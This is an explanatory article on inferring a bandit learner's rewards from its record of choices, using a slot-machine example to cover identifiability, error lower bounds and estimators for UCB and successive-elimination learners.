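# Inferring an agent's rewards from the record of its learning

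## What an agent's choices can reveal, and why an expert's reveal so little

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is the task of estimating an agent's goals from its behaviour. In ordinary reinforcement learning, an engineer writes a reward function, which assigns a number to each outcome, and a program learns to behave in a way that maximizes the total. In IRL, the reward function is unknown and must be estimated from observed behaviour. Kim, Shiragur and colleagues (2021), in *Reward Identification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, mention investors, farmers, doctors and animals as decision makers whose incentives scientists might infer this way.

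Most methods for inferring an agent's rewards assume that the agent is an expert, meaning that it already knows which option is best and takes it, perhaps with an occasional mistake, but many agents are still learning. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a film service customer who is still finding out which films they like and tries several genres before settling on thrillers. An observer who treats those early choices as an expert's will misread them, but knowing that the customer was learning may allow the observer to infer more from them than from an expert's choices.

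### A friend at the slot machines

*Learning from a Bandit Learner* (Petriconi, Menet and Vernade, 2026) introduces the problem with the example of a person watching a friend play slot machines in a casino. Suppose there are three machines, A, B and C, and each play pays either one coin or nothing. A pays on 70% of plays, B on 40% and C on 10%, so their average rewards are 0.7, 0.4 and 0.1. The friend doesn't know these figures at first but sees what each play pays, while the person watching sees only which machine the friend plays.

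This kind of repeated choice among options with unknown average payoffs is called a multi-armed bandit, after the old slang for a slot machine, and each option is an "arm". The friend is the learner, and the person watching is the observer. The sequence of choices, such as A, C, B, A, B, A, A, is the record. Its length is the horizon, T, and the number of times the learner chose a given machine is that machine's pull count, n.

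A learner has to divide its plays between exploration, which means trying machines to find out what they pay, and exploitation, which means playing the machine that looks best so far. A learner that explores too little can get stuck on a poor machine. If the friend tries each machine once, there is about an 11 in 100 chance that B pays and A and C don't. A friend who only exploits will then play B forever, because B's average will stay above zero while the averages for A and C remain at zero.

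A machine's gap is the best machine's average reward minus its own, which is 0.3 for B and 0.6 for C. Regret is the total reward the learner lost by not playing the best machine from the start. It equals the sum of each machine's gap times its pull count. If the friend plays 1,000 rounds and spends 60 of them on B and 20 on C, the expected loss is 60 × 0.3 + 20 × 0.6 = 30 coins, or 0.03 coins per round.

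A no-regret learner is one whose regret per round goes to zero as the horizon T grows. The name is slightly misleading, because total regret usually keeps growing. *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2019) cites the classic result that every strategy faces some bandits on which its expected regret grows at least as fast as the logarithm of T. The learner incurs this regret by playing inferior machines as it learns, and those plays are the interesting ones for an observer.

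The observer wants an estimator, a rule that turns the record into a guess at the rewards. An estimator is consistent if its error goes to zero as the record grows. The friend has an easy consistent estimator for any machine they keep playing, which is the average of the coins it gives them, but the observer can't use it because they don't see the coins.

### What an expert's record leaves open

If an expert who knows all three averages replaces the friend, the expert plays A in every round. In a second casino, where the machines are worth 0.7, 0.69 and 0, the expert also plays A in every round. The two records are identical, even though switching from A to B would lose, on average, 30 coins per hundred plays in the first casino and only one in the second.

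Watching the expert for longer does not help. If every combination of values between 0 and 1 is equally likely beforehand, the expert's first play rules out the two thirds of them in which B or C is the best machine, and later plays rule out nothing more. A reward function is identifiable when no other reward function would produce the same behaviour. When it is not identifiable, no estimator of it can be consistent. Guo, Agrawal and colleagues (2022) point out in *Learning from an Exploring Demonstrator* that bandits are an especially bad case, because an expert's choices show that the other arms are worse but not how much worse.

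Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, studied the general version, in which the agent moves through many situations, or states, and each action changes the odds of which state comes next. (This is a Markov decision process. A rule that picks an action in each state is a policy.) They characterized all the reward functions under which a given policy is optimal. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, restate the result for rewards that depend on the state. Let R be the list of rewards, one per state, and let γ be a discount factor between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Let P be the table of transition probabilities when the agent follows its policy, and Pₐ the table when it takes action a everywhere. The policy is optimal exactly when, for every action a,

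(P − Pₐ)(I − γP)⁻¹R ≥ 0.

The term (I − γP)⁻¹R is the total discounted reward that the agent collects from each state onwards if it follows its policy. Multiplying it by P gives the value of where the agent's own action leads, and multiplying it by Pₐ gives the value of where action a would lead instead. So the condition is that no single departure from the policy would increase this total. For the three slot machines, it reduces to two inequalities: A is worth at least as much as B, and at least as much as C.

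Inequalities of this kind narrow the possible rewards to a region but don't determine which reward in it is the right one. The region always includes the reward that is zero everywhere, because setting R to zero makes the left side zero and the condition then holds for any policy. An agent that gets nothing from any outcome has no reason to prefer one behaviour to another, so every behaviour is optimal for it, including the observed one. Ng and Russell called the general problem "degeneracy" and addressed it with a heuristic that prefers, among the rewards that fit, one that makes the observed policy beat its rivals by as much as possible. With rewards limited to between 0 and 1, that heuristic would put A at 1 and the other two at 0 in either casino, which is wrong in both.

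Amin and Singh distinguished three reasons why an agent's behaviour may not reveal its rewards. The first is that a constant reward fits any behaviour. The second is that multiplying all rewards by a positive number, or adding the same amount to each, changes no behaviour in any environment, so the rewards (1, 2, 3, 4) and (0, 1/3, 2/3, 1) represent the same incentives. They regard both of these as superficial. The third is that a single environment may not test the agent enough, and they showed that an experimenter who can redesign the environment at will can solve this problem with a small number of experiments.

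An experimenter could fix this in the casino by offering the expert a choice between B and a new lever that plays A with probability p and C otherwise. In the first casino the expert switches to the new lever once p passes 0.5, and in the second only once p passes about 0.986. By halving the range of p each time, the experimenter can find the switching point to within one percentage point in seven trials. The method works well if the experimenter can add levers to the casino, but an observer who has only a record of past choices cannot use it.

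### Experts who make mistakes

Another approach is to assume that the expert makes mistakes, and that these mistakes carry information about its rewards. A noisily rational agent knows the values and chooses better options more often, with a fixed rate of error. In the most common version, the Boltzmann model, the probability of choosing an option is proportional to exp(β × its value). The agent chooses at random when β is zero and approaches a perfect expert as β grows. *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ramachandran and Amir, 2007) belongs to this line of work and combines an expert's actions with prior knowledge to obtain a probability for each candidate reward function instead of a single answer.

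With β = 5, the expert's choices now differ between the two casinos. In the first, the expert plays A, B and C on 78.6%, 17.5% and 3.9% of rounds. In the second, the shares are 50.5%, 48.0% and 1.5%. The observer can also recover the gap of B from these shares by taking the logarithm of A's share divided by B's share, then dividing by β. For the first casino this gives ln(78.6/17.5)/5, which is 0.3, the correct value. A constant reward also no longer explains every behaviour. Kim and colleagues note this limit for the closely related maximum-entropy model, in which the agent gets a bonus for unpredictability. In the casino, a constant reward would predict that the agent plays each machine a third of the time.

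That is progress, but it depends heavily on β. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows that an observer who assumes the wrong noise level recovers the true reward multiplied by a constant. If the expert's β is 5 but the observer believes it is 10, the observer infers gaps of 0.15 and 0.3 for B and C instead of the true 0.3 and 0.6.

The shape of the noise matters just as much. Suppose the expert plays A 90% of the time and otherwise picks B or C with equal probability. The shares are then 90%, 5% and 5% in both casinos, so the observer again learns only that A is best. The Boltzmann model can recover the gaps between the rewards because it assumes in advance that mistakes become rarer, by an exact formula, the more reward they lose.

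In tasks with many states, some ambiguity remains even when the formula is right. Kim and colleagues describe a world in which every action sends the agent to a state picked uniformly at random. One state could be worth ten points more than the rest without changing the agent's behaviour, because no action makes that state more likely. More generally, *Efficient Reward Identification in Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (2025) restates the known formula for all the rewards that lead to a given maximum-entropy policy. Each reward equals the logarithm of the action's probability, plus any number ν(s) for the current state s, minus the discounted average of ν over the states that may come next. Every choice of ν gives a reward that produces the same behaviour.

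A more basic objection to Boltzmann rationality is that it doesn't describe an agent that is still learning. The noisily rational agent knows the values from the first round, so its hundredth choice follows the same probabilities as its first, whereas a learner's choices shift as evidence comes in. Abdel Sadek and colleagues state that Boltzmann rationality is not a model of learning or exploration, and they add a separate assumption that the agent's estimates improve over time.

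### Order, ratios, gaps and values

"Recovering the rewards" can mean at least four different things, and the two casinos help to keep them apart.

| What the observer recovers | First casino | Second casino |
|---|---|---|
| Order of the machines | A, B, C | A, B, C |
| Ratio of C's gap to B's gap | 2 | 70 |
| Gaps of B and C | 0.3 and 0.6 | 0.01 and 0.7 |
| Average rewards of A, B and C | 0.7, 0.4 and 0.1 | 0.7, 0.69 and 0 |

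Each row supports decisions that the row above it does not. If A breaks down, the order is enough to pick a replacement. The ratio shows whether that replacement is nearly as good as A or nearly as bad as C. Deciding whether to pay for a repair requires the gap itself, in coins. If the casino charges half a coin per play, deciding whether to go in at all requires the average rewards.

The order of the machines, from best to worst, is the easiest thing to infer from a learner's record. Guo and colleagues observe that an observer can sort the machines by number of plays, since a sensible learner plays better machines more. An expert's record does not give the full order, because B and C tie at zero plays. An observer who knows the form of the agent's rule but not its scale can recover only the ratios between the gaps. With the mistaken β, for example, both gaps came out at half their size,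 but C still looked twice as bad as B. To get the gaps in coins, the observer must also know the scale.

The observer can't recover the average rewards themselves from the choices alone, for a different reason. Suppose the casino pays an extra 0.2 coins for every play, on whichever machine. The averages rise to 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3, but the differences between them stay the same, so a learner who compares machines by their average payoffs makes exactly the same choices. A record of those choices can't show whether the casino paid the bonus. To find the averages, the observer needs one fact from outside the record, such as the best machine's average, and can then subtract each machine's gap from it. Guo and colleagues give their observer that value, and note that one could drop this assumption and estimate only the gaps.

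They justify this by what any "natural" learner would do, and the justification depends on the word "natural". Chan and colleagues discuss a player who follows "win-stay, lose-shift", staying on a machine that has just paid and leaving one that has not. This player stays on A after 70% of plays, so an observer can work out A's average reward from the stays alone. But win-stay, lose-shift is a poor strategy, because the player keeps visiting the bad machines at a steady rate forever and the regret per round never goes to zero. Learners that improve by comparing options do not reveal the absolute level of reward in this way.

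### During learning rather than after

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, raised the idea of watching a learner when he introduced the inverse problem to AI researchers in 1998. Guo and colleagues recount that he described the data as measurements of an agent's behaviour over time, and asked whether one could determine the reward "by observation during, rather than after, learning". He also recognised the limits of watching an expert. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) credit him with the observation that even perfect information about optimal behaviour does not identify the reward.

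Two years later Ng and Russell assumed optimal behaviour anyway, and much of the field followed. Chan and colleagues call "inverse reinforcement learning" something of a misnomer, because the agent in the standard problem is not learning. They think "inverse optimal control" fits better, the older name for the engineering version of the question, which *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2019) traces to Kalman in 1964.

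Watching the learning helps because the time an agent takes to give up on a machine depends on how far that machine trails the best. Suppose a friend plays all three machines in turn and drops one once its average trails the best average by more than 2/√n, where n is the number of plays each machine has had. This margin allows for luck, whose effect on an average shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. In the first casino, C trails by about 0.6 and is dropped after roughly 11 plays, while B trails by 0.3 and lasts for about 44. In the second casino, C is dropped after about 8 plays and B after about 40,000.

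An observer who knows the friend's rule can use the friend's choices to estimate the gap in coins without seeing any of the payouts. The friend dropped B after 44 plays, so B must have trailed by about 2/√44, or 0.3 coins, at that moment. The time at which a learner gives up an option therefore carries information about how bad the option looked. Guo and colleagues build on this intuition, and were the first to prove error bounds for rewards estimated from a single record.

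An observer can infer payoffs from when a learner stops playing a machine only if the payoffs influence when the learner stops. If a friend decides in advance to try each machine fifty times and then settle on the best, the friend will stop playing the other machines on schedule, however much they pay, and the observer will learn no more than from watching an expert.

The friend's choices also reflect how bad an option looked, which may differ from how bad it was. After 11 plays on each of A and C, chance alone typically shifts the difference between their averages by about 0.17 in either direction. An observer who relies on the friend's decision ends up with the same error, and no later round corrects it, because the friend never plays C again. A more patient learner can reduce the error. Someone who plans to play for longer has more to lose by dropping the wrong machine, and so has reason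 to demand stronger evidence and play C more times before dropping it.

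## The best accuracy possible from one record

The more often the friend tries a machine, the less luck should distort the observer's estimate of its gap. Guo and colleagues proved that the number of tries limits the observer's accuracy, however the observer analyses the record.

### The lower bound

Their theorem concerns machines that pay one coin or nothing, with average payoffs between 1/4 and 3/4. Let E[n] be the number of times the learner plays some inferior machine in T rounds, averaged over the luck of the payoffs. For any such casino and any learning rule, there is a second casino that causes trouble for every estimator. In at least one of the two, the estimator's expected error for that machine is at least

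(1/16) × min(1, 1/√E[n]).

If the friend plays B 60 times on average, this comes to about 0.008 coins. The bound holds even if the observer knows the learner's exact rule and the average payoff of the best machine.

The theorem needs a second casino because an observer can be right about one by accident. Someone who answers "0.4" without looking at the record makes no error in a casino where B is worth 0.4. Guo and colleagues could therefore prove only that no estimator does well in both casinos.

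The 1 in the formula matters when the learner rarely plays B. An expert never plays B, so the bound is 1/16, or about 0.06 coins. This understates the observer's difficulty, because if the observer knows only that B is worth between 0 and A's 0.7 coins, the safest guess is 0.35, which could be wrong by as much as 0.35.

### Two casinos that differ in one machine

Suppose B pays on 40% of plays in one casino and 44% in the other, while A and C are the same in both. Someone tosses a coin to pick the casino, the friend plays, and the observer gets the record. If the observer can't tell from the record which casino it came from, their guess for B will be off by at least 2 percentage points on average in at least one of the casinos, because the true values are 4 points apart.

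A record that contains clues lowers this figure. Let ε be the difference between the two versions of B. Let d be the largest difference in any event's probability between the two casinos, so d is 0 if they always look the same and 1 if the observer can always tell them apart. The expected error in the worse casino is at least (ε/2)(1 − d).

To limit d, the proof imagines an observer who has the full log of choices and payoffs. The friend chooses machines based on past payoffs, so this imagined observer could tell the casinos apart at least as well as the actual observer can. Only the payoffs from B in that log help tell them apart, because A and C pay the same in both casinos.

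Kaufmann, Cappé and Garivier (2014), in *On the Complexity of Best-Arm Identification in Multi-Armed Bandit Models*, had already worked out how much use such payoffs can be. They measure the evidence in a single payoff by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, D. To calculate it, one takes the logarithm of how much likelier a payoff is in the true casino than in the other, and averages this over the payoffs that the true casino produces. When the casinos differ in one machine, their inequality gives

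d ≤ √(E[n] × D / 2).

The inequality holds even though the learner decides as it goes along whether to play B again.

For payoffs in the permitted range, D is at most (16/3)ε², so halving the gap between the two versions of B reduces the evidence from each play to about a quarter. Guo and colleagues set ε to about 0.31/√E[n], which keeps d at or below 1/2. Even someone with the full log could then name the right casino at most 75% of the time. With 60 plays, ε is 0.04, which gives the 40% and 44% used earlier. The error is at least ε/4, or 0.077/√E[n], and the theorem rounds the constant 0.077 down to 1/16.

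The restriction to averages between 1/4 and 3/4 keeps D small. Payoffs from a machine that almost never pays are less noisy, so each play can provide more evidence. The restriction has to hold only for the machine whose value the observer is estimating, so the proof covers B in the original casino but not C, which pays on 10% of plays.

Guo and colleagues remark that the same bound applies to an observer who sees every payoff, since the argument doesn't depend on the payoffs being hidden. The bound limits what anyone can learn from a small sample. It is loose, because the average of 60 payoffs from B is typically off by about 0.05 coins, six times the bound. The useful part of the result is the factor 1/√E[n], which means that halving the error takes four times as many plays.

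More surprisingly, an observer who sees no payoffs can sometimes do nearly as well. For two families of learner, Guo and colleagues built estimators whose error is within a constant and a logarithmic factor of the bound. Their bound also assumes that playing one machine gives no information about another. *One Shot Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Stochastic Linear Bandits* (Guha, James and colleagues, 2024) proves a separate bound for options that share features.

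### Why longer records help so little

A good learner tries to keep E[n] small. Kaufmann and colleagues restate a 1985 result by Lai and Robbins on how little a learner can explore and still do well in every casino. In the long run, it must play an inferior machine at least about log T / D times, where D is now the divergence between that machine's payoffs and the best machine's. The most efficient learners achieve this minimum.

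For B in the first casino D is 0.192, which gives the following numbers.

| Rounds in the record | Plays of B | Lower bound on the error, in coins | Typical error from averaging B's payoffs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 36 | 0.010 | 0.065 |
| 1,000,000 | 72 | 0.007 | 0.046 |
| 1,000,000,000,000 | 144 | 0.005 | 0.033 |

Halving the bound takes four times as many plays of B, so log T has to quadruple, and a record of 1,000 rounds would have to grow to 10¹² rounds. At one play per second, the shorter record takes 17 minutes and the longer one about 32,000 years. The error can still go to zero as the record grows, so a consistent estimator is possible, but an observer of an efficient learner gains very little by waiting.

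The bound also rises roughly in proportion to a machine's gap, because the number of times an efficient learner plays a machine is roughly inversely proportional to the square of its gap. In simulations with four options worth 1, 2/3, 1/3 and 0, Guo and colleagues found that the options with the largest gaps were the hardest to estimate. As a percentage of the gap, though, the bound is about the same for a very bad machine as for a mediocre one.

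An observer could infer the rewards more accurately from a learner that explored more. Petriconi and colleagues point out that the error shrinks as a power of T only if the learner explores much more than it needs to for its own purposes. If it played B about √T times, for example, the observer could halve the bound with a record 16 times as long, instead of a billion times.

The observer's error bound shrinks only as the learner's regret grows. With only two machines, regret is the gap times the number of plays of the worse one, so Guo and colleagues can restate the bound as an error of at least a constant times √(gap/regret). Sixty plays of B cost the friend an expected 18 coins. To halve the observer's bound, the friend would have to play B 240 times and lose an expected 72 coins.

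### Exploration that reveals nothing

Plenty of exploration doesn't guarantee a good estimate. The friend who tries each machine fifty times and then settles on the best is using a rule called explore-then-commit. In the version Guo and colleagues discuss, the learner explores for a number of rounds proportional to T^(2/3), regardless of the payoffs, and then plays the machine with the best average until the end. Exploration takes up a shrinking share of the record as T grows, so this is a no-regret learner.

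Suppose T is one million and the learner tries each of the three machines 10,000 times. The lower bound for B is only 0.0006 coins, and an observer who saw the payoffs could estimate B's average to within about 0.004. But an observer who sees only the choices sees 30,000 scheduled plays followed by 970,000 plays of one machine.

Only the final commitment depends on the payoffs. In the first casino, where B is worth 0.4, the learner almost always commits to A. In the second, where B is worth 0.69, it commits to B by chance about 6% of the time. An observer with hundreds of these records could estimate the gap from the share of learners that chose B. But a single record ending in A barely helps distinguish the casinos, because that ending occurs nearly 100% of the time in the first and 94% in the second.

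The lower bound does not account for this because its proof assumes the observer sees the full log, including the payoffs. Here the payoffs contain almost all the evidence about B, and almost none of that evidence affects the choices.

### When play counts are enough

Unlike explore-then-commit, efficient learners adjust their exploration to the gaps, and the simplest trace of this is the number of times they play each machine. For a typical efficient learner, the pull count n of an inferior machine is about c × log T / gap², where c is some constant. An observer might therefore estimate the gap as

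C₀ × √(log T / n),

using the same C₀ for every machine. This would be convenient, because the observer would not need to know the learner's rule.

Guo and colleagues show that this estimate is not consistent. Substituting the formula for n into it gives the true gap multiplied by C₀/√c, which does not depend on T. If C₀ is 1 and c is 2, a true gap of 0.3 is estimated as 0.21 after a thousand rounds and also after a trillion. In simulations, they tried values of C₀ from 0.2 to 1.5. For any given record, the estimate from the largest value is 7.5 times the estimate from the smallest.

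If c were the same for every machine, the observer would at least get the ratios of the gaps right. But c can differ between machines, even for a very good learner, because the Lai–Robbins figure depends on the divergence D and not on the gap alone. Suppose three machines pay on 95%, 90% and 20% of plays. The gaps are 0.05 and 0.75, a ratio of 15. A learner that achieves the Lai–Robbins figure plays the middle machine about 92 times as often as the worst, so the observer's formula gives a ratio of √92, or about 9.6. A learner that treats all payoffs as equally noisy plays the middle machine 225 times as often as the worst, and the formula gives the correct 15. The observer can't tell whether the formula's ratio is right without knowing which kind of learner produced the counts.

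The count is enough if the observer knows both the rule and its constant. Fan and Glynn (2022), in *The Typical Behavior of Bandit Algorithms*, proved results that imply this for two of the most popular rules. One is the upper confidence bound rule (UCB), which adds a bonus of σ√(2 log t / n) to each machine's average at round t and plays the machine with the highest total. The other is Thompson sampling, which draws a random value for each machine from the learner's current beliefs and plays the machine with the highest draw. In both, σ is a setting that reflects how noisy the designer expected the payoffs to be. As a single run gets longer, n / log T tends to 2σ²/gap², even if the designer was wrong about the noise. The observer can therefore get a consistent estimate by setting C₀ to σ√2.

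Late in the record, a UCB learner has played A so often that A's bonus is close to zero. It plays B again only when B's bonus is large enough to make up the gap of 0.3, and every play of B shrinks that bonus. The number of B plays therefore stays near the value at which B's bonus equals the gap.

Fan and Glynn also worked out how much the count varies from run to run. Their result implies an error in the estimated gap of about s/√n in a long record, where s is the standard deviation of the machine's payoffs. The average of n payoffs has the same error, so an observer who knows the rule can estimate the gap almost as accurately without seeing the coins. With σ at 0.5, UCB would play B about 38 times in 1,000 rounds of the first casino, and the observer would estimate the gap as 0.3, give or take 0.08.

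An observer who assumes the wrong σ gets only the ratios of the gaps right, as with a wrong β in the Boltzmann model. Guo and colleagues note that their own estimators have the same limitation, and that applications often need only the ratios.

Small gaps cause a different problem. In the second casino, where B trails by only 0.01, the formula predicts about 35,000 plays of B in a record of 1,000 rounds. The learner actually divides its plays almost evenly between A and B, so the observer sees about 500 plays of B and estimates a gap of 0.08. The formula fails because A's bonus is still as large as B's. *UCB algorithms for multi-armed bandits* (2024) likewise reports simulations of two-armed bandits in which the Lai–Robbins formula matched the learner's expected regret only when the gap was large.

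Even with a large gap and the right σ, the observer may watch an unlucky run. Fan and Glynn describe runs in which the learner underestimates the best machine and so plays a worse one for a long time. The observer of such a run would conclude that the worse machine has a small gap, or that it is the best one, and would have no second run to compare it with. When σ matches the real noise, the probability that the learner loses more than x coins through such an underestimate falls only about as fast as 1/x. Doubling σ² makes this probability fall roughly as 1/x², but the learner then plays inferior machines about twice as often in ordinary runs.

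## Learners that keep confidence intervals

To turn a play count into a gap, the observer has to know what makes the learner give up on a machine. Guo and colleagues found a way to do this for two families of learner, both of which keep a confidence interval for every machine. A confidence interval is a range around the machine's average payoff so far that very probably contains its true average. It extends on either side of that average by a width of

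w(n) = √(2 log T / n),

where n is the number of times the learner has played the machine and T is the horizon. If T is 100,000, the width is 0.48 coins after 100 plays and 0.048 after 10,000.

An interval's width depends only on T and n, which are both in the record, so an observer who knows the formula can work out how wide every interval was in every round. The observer can't see the intervals' centres, which depend on the payoffs. But the learner drops a machine, or goes back to it, when the intervals reach a particular arrangement, so the timing of its choices shows how far apart the centres were.

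These intervals are extremely conservative. For payoffs between 0 and 1, the probability that a machine's interval ever fails to contain its true average is at most 2/T³, which is 2 in 10¹⁵ when T is 100,000. A learner that uses them plays bad machines many times before giving them up, which lowers its total payoff but helps the observer.

### Successive elimination

The simpler rule is successive elimination, which *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (2019) traces to work by Even-Dar and colleagues in 2002. The learner plays in sweeps, trying each remaining machine once per sweep. After each sweep it looks at the averages and permanently drops any machine that trails the leader by at least 2w(n). At that point the whole of the dropped machine's interval lies below the leader's. Once a single machine remains, the learner plays it until the end. (Guha and colleagues later studied a learner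 that drops options in phases.)

This learner is a stricter version of the friend who dropped a machine once it trailed by 2/√n. With T at 100,000, the learner's threshold 2w(n) is about 9.6/√n. In the first casino, where A, B and C are worth 0.7, 0.4 and 0.1, the learner typically needs about 1,023 plays to drop B, while the friend needed 44.

Suppose an observer has a record of 100,000 rounds in which the learner played A 98,500 times, B 1,200 times and C 300 times. These counts determine the whole history. The learner rotated through A, B and C for 900 rounds and then dropped C. It alternated between A and B for another 1,800 rounds, dropped B, and played A for the remaining 97,300. A machine's switching round is the last round in which the learner tried it, which is round 900 for C and round 2,700 for B.

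Let D be the amount by which B's average trailed A's in the learner's own tally. The observer knows two things about it:

- After 1,199 plays of each, the learner kept B, so D was less than 2w(1,199), or 0.2772.
- After 1,200 plays of each, the learner dropped B, so D was at least 2w(1,200), or 0.2770.

These two moments are only one sweep apart. One more payoff can move each average by at most 1/1,200, so D can have changed by at most 0.0017 in that time. D was therefore between 0.2770 and 0.2788 when the learner dropped B. The observer can thus work out the difference between the learner's two averages to within 0.002 without seeing any of the coins.

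Guo and colleagues turn this into an estimator by ignoring the small uncertainty that remains:

gap = 2w(n), with n counted at the switching round.

For B, this gives 0.277. For C, it gives 2w(300), or 0.554. B's estimated gap is half of C's because the learner played B four times as often and the width shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. If the observer also knows that A is worth 0.7, they can estimate that B is worth 0.423 and C is worth 0.146.

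The learner could easily have produced this record in the first casino, where the true gaps are 0.3 and 0.6. The estimates would then be off by 0.023 and 0.046, almost entirely because of luck in the payoffs. After 1,200 plays of each machine, chance typically shifts the difference between A's and B's averages by about 0.019, and after 300 plays it shifts the difference between A's and C's by about 0.032.

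The method works only for a machine the learner has dropped. In the second casino, where B is worth 0.69 and trails A by only 0.01, the learner would need more than 900,000 sweeps to eliminate B. A record of 100,000 rounds would end with the learner still alternating between A and B, after about 49,900 plays of each. The observer could conclude only that B's average trailed A's by less than 0.043.

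### The upper-confidence-bound rule

A learner that follows the upper-confidence-bound rule (UCB) uses the same intervals but never rules a machine out. It plays each machine once, then always plays the one with the highest score. A machine's score is its average plus its bonus, which here is w(n), so the score is the top of the interval. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes this as acting on an optimistic but statistically plausible view of the average rewards.

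In the version that Guo and colleagues analyse, w(n) contains the fixed horizon T, so B's score doesn't change while the learner is playing A. The learner returns to B when A's score falls to B's, either because A has had a run of low rewards or because A's interval has narrowed. Playing B narrows B's interval, and B's score usually drops below A's again. Chen and Lu (2025), in *A characterization of sample adaptivity in UCB data*, describe the result as a system that keeps the scores of all the machines nearly equal.

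The learner might play B at any time, so the switching round must be defined more carefully, as the last round in which the learner played B and later returned to A. If a record ends A, B, A, A, B, the switching round is the earlier of those two plays of B. The observer can't use the final one because they don't know whether the learner would have returned to A.

At the switching round, the learner chose B, so B's score was at least as high as A's:

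average of B + w(n_B) ≥ average of A + w(n_A).

Rearranged, this says that B's average trailed A's by at most w(n_B) − w(n_A). When the learner next played A, the inequality pointed the other way, and B's average trailed A's by at least the new value of w(n_B) − w(n_A). In between, the learner had not touched A, and B had gained a single payoff. The two limits are therefore almost the same, and the estimator is

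gap = w(n_B) − w(n_A).

For example, suppose T = 100,000 and, at a switching round, the learner had played B 100 times and A 10,000 times. The widths are 0.480 for B and 0.048 for A, so the estimated gap is their difference, about 0.43. Allowing for the one extra payoff, the learner's average for B was between 0.420 and 0.432 below its average for A.

The two formulas give quite different answers for the same counts. Under elimination, 1,200 plays of B meant a gap of 0.277. Under UCB, if the learner had played A about 98,500 times by the switching round, 1,200 plays of B would mean a gap of 0.139 − 0.015, or about 0.12. The elimination learner waits until the bottom of A's interval is above the top of B's, while the UCB learner compares the two tops, so it needs much less evidence to turn away from B. *A Simple and Optimal Policy Design with Safety against Heavy-Tailed Risk* (2022) sets out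 the two rules side by side and notes their similar structure. An observer can tell them apart by eye, since elimination produces regular rotations that stop abruptly, while UCB produces scattered returns to B.

Subtracting A's width matters most when the gap is small. Khamaru and Zhang (2024), in *Inference with the Upper Confidence Bound Algorithm*, proved that as T grows, the play counts of a UCB learner settle at values determined by the gaps. Rearranging their formula shows that the gap equals the inferior machine's width minus the best machine's, which is the same relation the estimator uses. In the second casino, the formula predicts about 29,300 plays of B and 70,700 of A in 100,000 rounds. Using B's width alone would give a gap of 0.028, nearly three times too large. Subtracting A's width of 0.018 gives the correct 0.010. Luck in the payoffs would still shift this estimate by about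 0.003 in a typical run.

### How large the error is

Guo and colleagues' main theorem covers both estimators. For K machines with payoffs between 0 and 1, the expected error for any inferior machine is at most

constant × √(log(E[n] × √K) / E[n]),

where E[n] is the expected number of times the learner plays that machine. This is within a constant and the square root of a logarithm of their lower bound, and of the error from averaging the hidden payoffs.

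The theorem applies only if T, the length of the record, is at least 64 times the sum, over the inferior machines, of log T / gap². The observer needs to know which machine is best in order to measure the others against it, and in a record this long, the machine the learner played most often is almost certainly the best one. For the first casino, 8,000 rounds are enough. The second casino needs about 10 million because B is so close to A.

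For two machines, Guo and colleagues restate the theorem in terms of regret, as they did with the lower bound. The observer's error is then of order √(gap/regret), which is the best possible rate, apart from a logarithmic factor.

To study learners that explore more than they need to, Guo and colleagues add a setting α between 0 and 1 and replace log T in the width with (T^α − 1)/α. As α approaches zero, this expression approaches log T, which gives the standard rule. Larger values of α widen every interval, so the learner takes longer to give up on any option, and its regret grows in proportion to T^α instead of log T. The following figures for the first casino assume T = 100,000 and payoffs close to their averages.

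| Learner | Plays of B | Plays of C | Coins lost | Typical error in B's gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCB, standard width | 232 | 61 | 106 | 0.032 |
| UCB, α = 0.25 | 1,183 | 331 | 553 | 0.014 |
| Elimination, standard width | 1,023 | 256 | 460 | 0.021 |
| Elimination, α = 0.25 | 5,967 | 1,492 | 2,685 | 0.009 |

The standard elimination learner plays B more than four times as often as the standard UCB learner, but the observer's error is only a third smaller. When an elimination learner drops B, it has played A no more often than B, so random error in A's average adds almost as much to the observer's error as random error in B's. A UCB learner has played A tens of thousands of times by then, so its estimate of A's average is almost exact.

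The value of α also affects how much the observer gains from a longer record. With α at 0.25, the learner plays B roughly T^0.25 times, so halving the error takes a record about 256 times as long. With the standard width, a record of 1,000 rounds would have to grow to 10¹² rounds to halve the error. The estimators' consistency doesn't depend on α, though. Even under the standard width, the number of plays of B grows without limit, so the error goes to zero.

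### The learner's luck becomes the observer's error

Both estimators recover the difference between the learner's averages, which differs slightly from the true difference between the machines' payout rates. Suppose B has a 40% chance of paying on each play but happens to pay on 43% of plays. The UCB learner then overestimates B and plays it about 283 times instead of 232. An observer who applies the formula gets 0.27, which matches the difference between the learner's averages but is 0.03 below the true difference.

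Chen and Lu worked out how the counts and averages vary together for a UCB learner with two machines. When one machine is much better than the other, the worse machine's count and its average payoff become perfectly correlated as the record grows. In that limit, the count carries the same information as the average of the hidden payoffs, which is why an observer who counts plays does about as well as one who averages the payoffs, but no better. Luck at the better machine hardly matters in this case, and Fan and Glynn found the same with more machines. When the two machines are nearly equal, luck at either one affects the count by the same amount.

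Most of Guo and colleagues' proof shows that the learner's averages are close to the true values at the switching round. This would be a textbook exercise if the number of plays were fixed in advance, but the learner chose it in response to the payoffs, which creates several difficulties.

The learner's averages tend to be too low. If B's early rewards happen to be low, the learner stops playing it and the average stays low. If they happen to be high, the learner keeps playing B, and later rewards pull the average back towards the true value. Nie, Tian and colleagues (2017), in *Why Adaptively Collected Data Have Negative Bias*, proved that averages are biased downwards under a broad class of rules like this. They give the example of a clinical trial that assigns more patients to treatments with promising early results, which will tend to underestimate the effect of each treatment.

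*Are sample means in multi-armed bandits positively or negatively biased?* (2019) confirmed the direction of the bias in simulations. The three options had mean rewards of 1, 2 and 3, each with a standard deviation of 1, and each learner made 200 choices. Over 10,000 runs, the averages for all three options were too low under both UCB and Thompson sampling.

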